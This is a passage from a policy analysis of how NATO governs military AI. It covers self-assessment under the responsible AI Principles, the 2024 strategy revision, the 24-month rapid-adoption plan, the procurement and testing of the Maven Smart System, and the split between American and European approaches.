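When the toolkit was still called "Responsible", CDAO offered teams help with "potential risks and ethical considerations". The AI Assurance page omits "ethical considerations" but still refers to the department's ethical principles. It is not public whether NATO's copy receives the updates.

### How the procedure could fail

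Project owners assess their own work. They know the system best, but they also want it to go ahead, so even an honest owner who has spent two years on a tool will tend to interpret an ambiguous test result favourably. If this were happening at NATO, nearly all the assessments would be favourable, and systems with good assessments would fail about as often as the rest. The easiest way to check would be for another team to reassess a random sample of projects without seeing the owners' answers. The founding summary neither requires this nor rules it out.

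NATO does not appear to have published any results from the self-assessments, so outsiders cannot tell whether the procedure works well or is ignored. It would help if NATO published yearly totals of its AI projects, the projects that completed an assessment, and the projects that changed or stopped because of one. These totals need not reveal anything secret. If hundreds of assessments never changed a project, they would almost certainly be a formality. The lack of published results also undermines the board's aim of building trust, because neither the public nor innovators can put much faith in checks whose results they never see.

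The founding summary gives the board no power to stop a project. Others at NATO presumably have that power, such as whoever controls the budget or the commander who would use the tool, so an unfavorable assessment could still have consequences if it reached them. Project records would show whether it did. An assessment had no force if the system went into service with a serious concern still open and nobody had signed a decision to accept the risk.

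The board must also make sure that its work does not raise "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly. Every test takes time, so a manager with a deadline can call almost any test unnecessary. If that weakened the assessments, questions would disappear from later versions of a toolkit, or become optional, without evidence that they had been useless. The American toolkit may offer a small example. In February 2024, the filter that picked out the most essential questions was labelled "GATE". In Johnson's slides from September 2025, the "Rapid Deployment Toolkit" does that job. The questions may be identical, but the name now suggests going faster rather than stopping.

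### The case for a board without teeth

The Allies probably would not have agreed to a stronger board, at least for their own forces. NATO decides by consensus, so every government would have had to consent to an inspector with authority over its own weapons. Voluntary tools at least give officials who want better checks at home something to work from. Sovereignty is a much weaker reason to avoid independent checks in the NATO Enterprise, which the Allies already run together. They could have required such checks there without giving up any control of their own forces, but they chose self-assessment.

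According to Breaking Defense, Johnson hoped that Allies would eventually trust each other's systems enough to connect them in combined operations. If another country had certified a model and its process matched the American one, he said, "we may not have to run it through our process". This mutual recognition would save a lot of time. It would also give Allies some incentive to assess carefully without a central inspector, because partners would retest everything from an Ally known for careless assessments.

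For mutual recognition to work, the receiving Ally has to see the evidence behind a certificate and know that the tests covered the same version of the model in conditions like its own. A shared toolkit helps because everyone records the same things in the same format. But a small Ally with few testers might accept whatever a larger one sends. Johnson presented mutual recognition as an ambition and gave no example of an Ally that had relied on another's certification.

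The two processes also have to stay aligned, and American policy has changed since he spoke. Defense One (2026) reported that the Pentagon's new AI strategy has a section on "Responsible AI" with the slogan "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The strategy also requires contracts for AI services to include "any lawful use" language. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, argues that Europeans had assumed the AI-enabled weapons they buy from the United States would keep to the agreed principles, and that Washington has since "cast aside many of the concerns that underpinned NATO's AI Strategy". An American assessment may still cover everything it covered in 2024, since the toolkit still refers to the Pentagon's ethical principles. But a European Ally wanting to rely on one would now have to check which questions the Americans had asked and which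 answers they had accepted.

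## What the 2024 revision changed and whether the Principles hold as adoption speeds up

NATO's leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy at their Washington summit in July 2024, less than three years after the first. Generative AI, which produces text, code, images and sound, had since become powerful and widely available. In a presentation that May, Nguyen said the revision had "a focus on accelerating responsible adoption", and warned that the technology was outpacing rules and standards. As in 2021, NATO published only a summary.

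### The two summaries compared

The 2024 revision did not change the six Principles. NATO's new summary gives only their names, so the 2021 wording still applies. The four aims are nearly the same, and most of the changes are in the details.

| Subject | 2021 summary | July 2024 summary |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | "Proposals for" use cases, new structures and programmes | "Delivery of" use cases |
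| Protection of NATO's own AI | Protect and monitor it | Also "manage related risks" |
| Hostile use | "Malicious use" by state and non-state actors | "Adversarial use" |
| Types of AI | No distinction | Generative AI and frontier or foundation models, as distinct from narrow AI |
| Desired outcomes | None listed | Nine |
| Testing | NATO test centres to develop best practices | An alliance-wide testing and validation landscape |
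| Disinformation | Could create distrust of military AI | Could also sway elections, divide societies and target women |
| Resources | Data infrastructure and skilled staff | Also energy use and scarce public training data |
| Risk assessment before NATO deploys AI | Promised | Absent |

The change from "malicious" to "adversarial" looks minor. The new word is, if anything, broader, because an opponent can use AI lawfully and still threaten the alliance.

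NATO counts six outcomes in the 2021 strategy and nine in the revision, but the 2021 summary didn't list the original six, so outsiders can't tell exactly which are new. One of the nine is "measurable steps" to put AI into Allied forces through the NATO Defence Planning Process, in which Allies agree what each will contribute and NATO reviews their progress. This gives NATO some influence over national forces, while the Review Board has none. But the steps measure only adoption, so a government could report that it had put AI into ten systems without reporting how it tested any of them. NATO attached no such measure to the matching outcome for responsible use, a growing range of standards and templates.

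The plans for testing are more promising. NATO wants Allied test facilities to be able to check whether an AI application is safe and follows the Principles. People outside a project would then examine it, which would correct the main weakness of self-assessment. By March 2024, DIANA's network had 182 test centres. However, the summary does not require any project to use them, and NATO admitted that it still had to learn what testers and certification bodies were available.

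Since then, some of the most visible progress has been on drones. In March 2026 a NATO test range in Latvia ran its first campaign for uncrewed systems. An official told the UK Defence Journal, in *NATO races to build counter drone marketplace*, that the testers were adapting a civilian European standard for counter-drone equipment. They wanted something more flexible than a full standard, so the method could change with the technology. That is sensible, but testing whether a system stops drones covers part of the Reliability Principle and little else.

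NATO's promise of risk assessments probably still applies, since the revision updates the first strategy rather than replacing it. NATO also added that responsible adoption should reflect the UN General Assembly's "landmark resolution on AI", presumably the March 2024 resolution, which covers only non-military AI.

The 2024 summary does not name the Review Board, although it calls for assessment templates and review processes, which are the board's kind of work. NATO still lists the board today, and the unpublished full strategy may well mention it, so the omission does not show that NATO has dropped it. The omission does suggest that NATO did not use the revision to announce new powers for the board or a new date for its overdue certification standard.

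### General-purpose models and "well-defined use cases"

The requirement for well-defined use cases, like the Governability Principle's reference to "intended functions", suits a system that does one thing, such as a vehicle detector. A large language model, the kind of general-purpose model behind chatbots, can translate, summarise reports, write code and suggest plans. Its users keep finding new uses for it, so nobody can list them all in advance, let alone test them.

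A model is hard to test even when its use is known. Whether a photograph contains a vehicle has one right answer, but an intelligence report has many acceptable summaries, and a fluent one may omit the most important point. Armed forces that buy a commercial model usually can't inspect its training data, which makes traceability harder. When the supplier replaces the model, every tool built on it may behave differently.

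The wording of the Principles offers a partial solution, because they apply to AI *applications*. NATO could treat each application as a separate system with its own use case, even if fifty of them share one model. If a tool uses a language model only to find the names of military units in reports, an assessor can count the units it misses and the ones it invents. This approach works much less well for an open chat window, whose use case would be something like "answer questions".

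Retesting also takes a lot of work. In a hypothetical force with fifty applications that each need two working days of retesting, monthly changes to the model would keep about five people busy full time. A force with that workload might retest only its riskiest applications. Requirements also differ between military settings, and a single language model may serve a ship, an air base and a headquarters at once.

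The revision does not solve this problem, at least in its public summary. NATO recognised that general-purpose models carry different risks from narrow AI, and called the safety concerns "significant, particularly for military use". Its stated response was to influence international norms. It also called for more use cases with specific requirements, which fits the application-by-application approach but leaves out chatbots that people can use for many different tasks. NATO also called it vital to use the new technologies, where applicable, "as soon as possible".

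### The 24-month limit

NATO's *Rapid Adoption Action Plan*, which leaders endorsed in The Hague in June 2025, commits Allies to adopt new technological products, in general, within "a maximum of 24 months". The plan covers far more than AI. It also calls on national procurement staff to accept "more acquisition and procedural risks". NATO's reason was competition, and Euronews (2025) quoted Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, the assistant secretary general responsible for innovation, as saying that the alliance was in "a tech race".

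Two years is enough time for a team to define a use case, test a system and retest it, and software that takes ten years to buy is obsolete when it arrives. Governments can also reasonably accept the risk of buying a product that proves useless. Accepting procedural risk is more worrying, because an assessment against the Principles is itself a procedure, and a manager in a hurry could skip it.

NATO does not mention the Principles in its current description of the plan, though it does promise "NATO standards of approval that build trust", which could include the Principles. But the Review Board's certification standard appears to be almost three years late, which is longer than NATO now allows for adopting a product.

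The pressure for speed has continued. In the UK Defence Journal article *NATO says 24 month rapid tech adoption target is achievable*, an official said governments should accept more risk in procurement. At the Ankara summit in July 2026, NATO restated the commitment and said Allies were delivering on it.

### How NATO bought and tested Maven

The Maven Smart System is the best public test of NATO's commitments, because NATO owns and runs it. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017. NATO's Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) completed the purchase from the American company Palantir on 25 March 2025. According to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), Maven helps Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations, combine intelligence, plan, choose targets and decide faster. Its tools include language models.

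The purchase took six months from the first statement of requirements, one of the fastest in NATO's history, and NATO expected to start using the system within another 30 days. Allies agreed to buy it without a competition. A representative of SHAPE, the command's headquarters, told Janes that nine NATO countries were already using Maven in real operations. That is some evidence that the system works, though a system that works for one headquarters may still fail with another's data.

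NATO does not appear to have said publicly how it assessed Maven against the Principles. NCIA wrote that commanders could use AI "safely and securely", but its announcement mentions neither the Principles nor the Review Board. The Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), on Maven meeting all of the command's requirements in June 2026, does not mention them either. It does describe a year of extensive tests, some of them during a major exercise, and full security accreditation. Accreditation allows Maven to run on NATO's classified network but does not show how often the system's suggestions are wrong. Rozouvan reported in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* that Maven also complies with two NATO standards, but these concern how to label data.

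Lieutenant Colonel Amanda Gustave, SHAPE's chief data officer, came closest to connecting the Principles with Maven. Her slides for a 2026 talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Military Operations Research*, list the six Principles, the Review Board and a "Certification Standards Framework" under NATO's responsible AI policy, and then describe Maven at length. They do not mention an assessment of Maven. The framework may be the missing certification standard or only a plan for one.

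Gustave's slides illustrate what an assessor would need to examine. In one Maven workflow, software reads raw intelligence reports, picks out people, places and things, suggests how they are related, and builds a picture of the enemy's forces for wargames and simulations. The workflow exists because analysts take too long to read the reports. If the software invents a link between two units, an analyst who no longer reads the reports is unlikely to notice. This may do little harm in a wargame, but using the same picture to choose targets would be a new use case, and the Reliability Principle would require new tests.

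Some of Maven's features support the Principles. Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs NATO's Maven task force, told Defence iQ in *Warfighting at Machine Speed* that the team was building a record of where each piece of data came from and what changed it, which traceability requires. He also said that AI should offer options while a person makes the decision, and that a person must stay in the loop for lethal engagements. But he complained that NATO and Europe "over-regulate", and he valued full accreditation partly because it let his team add software without repeating the process.

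This makes a single assessment at the time of purchase inadequate. Users build new applications inside Maven themselves, and by the spring of 2026 there were about fifty. David, whose own team had eight members, expected hundreds of people to be building software by the end of the year, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*. Somebody has to define a use case for each application and test it, but NATO has not said who. A year after the purchase, Vice Admiral Morley, a NATO deputy commander, told Janes that NATO was still "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us", which makes it hard to believe that anyone had fully defined Maven's uses before the purchase.

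NATO may have assessed Maven thoroughly in private, and much of any assessment of targeting software would have to stay secret. But NATO could say, without helping an enemy, that an assessment took place, who carried it out and which Principles caused difficulty.

### The American case for speed

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration now calls the Defense Department, argued in an AI strategy dated 9 January that military AI is a race and that commercial models improve too fast for a force to rely on one that is months old. In its view, the side that learns fastest wins, so small teams should give tools to troops, collect feedback within days and fix what fails. The department concluded that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

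The strategy sets deadlines for this. Suppliers' latest models should reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements not set by statute. Testing and certification appear in a list about "blockers", but it is unclear whether the department wants to remove tests or only to get them done faster. The required metrics cover speed, usage, effect on the mission and the "objectivity" of models, but none specifically measures errors in the field.

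President Trump's directive of 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), adds the moral argument that AI can protect soldiers and spare civilians by making operations more precise, while competitors use it with little regard for human oversight. On this view, the "undue bureaucracy" of earlier administrations also did harm.

This argument has merit, because an army that keeps a worse targeting tool for two extra years also keeps making that tool's mistakes. But learning by doing depends on quick, clear feedback. Office workers soon notice when software garbles a spreadsheet, whereas it may take months to establish whom an air strike killed, and sometimes nobody ever does. The case for learning by doing is therefore weakest for the systems whose errors do the most harm.

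The memorandum also requires more caution than its reputation suggests. AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and commanders remain accountable for its lawful use. The White House gave officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods and 90 days to update the directive on autonomous weapons. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is close to NATO's governability. Its definition of robustness includes performance "outside intended operating conditions", which makes it stricter than NATO's promise to test systems within their use cases and a better fit for general-purpose models.

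The memorandum has no equivalent of NATO's commitments to explainability or traceability, and it refers to American law without naming international humanitarian law. On bias, both American documents address ideology in the models, while NATO's commitment covers traits such as gender and ethnicity.

### How far the Allies have split

ICDS (2026) uses these two documents to argue that Washington has set aside concerns behind NATO's strategy. It describes a "clear cultural gap" in which the United States puts speed first and rejects regulatory constraints, while Europeans ask how to make AI safe, transparent and accountable. The Pentagon's strategy supports this description well, but the memorandum supports it only in part because it keeps the requirements for testing and human accountability.

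The European side is also less settled than the contrast with Washington implies. The German and Dutch governments are firmer about the Principles, but they may not be able to check whether military AI follows them. In the Bundestag's *Einsatz von KI-gestützten Zielsystemen im militärischen Kontext und völkerrechtliche Implikationen* (2026), the German government called human control centrally important, but noted that neither the UN nor the EU has a mechanism for a final legal review of AI-supported targeting systems. In May 2026, the Dutch government told parliament that it endorsed NATO's Principles but was still studying how to verify and validate military AI (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van de leden Jagtenberg en El Boujdaini*, 2026).

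The European dispute over Palantir is also not mainly about responsible use. Reuters' *Germany's military shuns Palantir for now, cyber chief tells Handelsblatt* (2026) reported that a German commander ruled out contracts for now because he would not give a company's staff access to the national database. The Netherlands will keep using Palantir until a European system is ready, which it expects in mid-2028. Until then, only vetted Palantir employees with Dutch nationality may enter the network, the data stay in the Netherlands, and the company's staff take no part in operations, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2026).

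Those safeguards protect Dutch control of the data, but they do not reduce false alarms or help an operator understand a recommendation. France and Germany have also pledged to work on a European alternative, starting from the French command system Arcadia, according to The Next Web's *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival*. Arcadia would need the same assessment as Maven. ICDS wants Europeans to speed up their own deployment of military AI so that they can manage without the United States.

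### NATO's position in late 2026

NATO's innovation page still presents the six Principles and the 2024 revision as current policy and mentions no Ally that has withdrawn from either. But it lists accelerating adoption as the first aim and setting an example of responsible use as the second, while both strategies put responsible use first. This may just be an editor's choice, though it fits with NATO's decision to set deadlines for adoption.

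The text of the Principles will probably survive whatever happens in US politics. Dropping or rewriting it would require all 32 Allies to agree, and a government that finds the Principles inconvenient can more easily interpret the word "appropriate" loosely.
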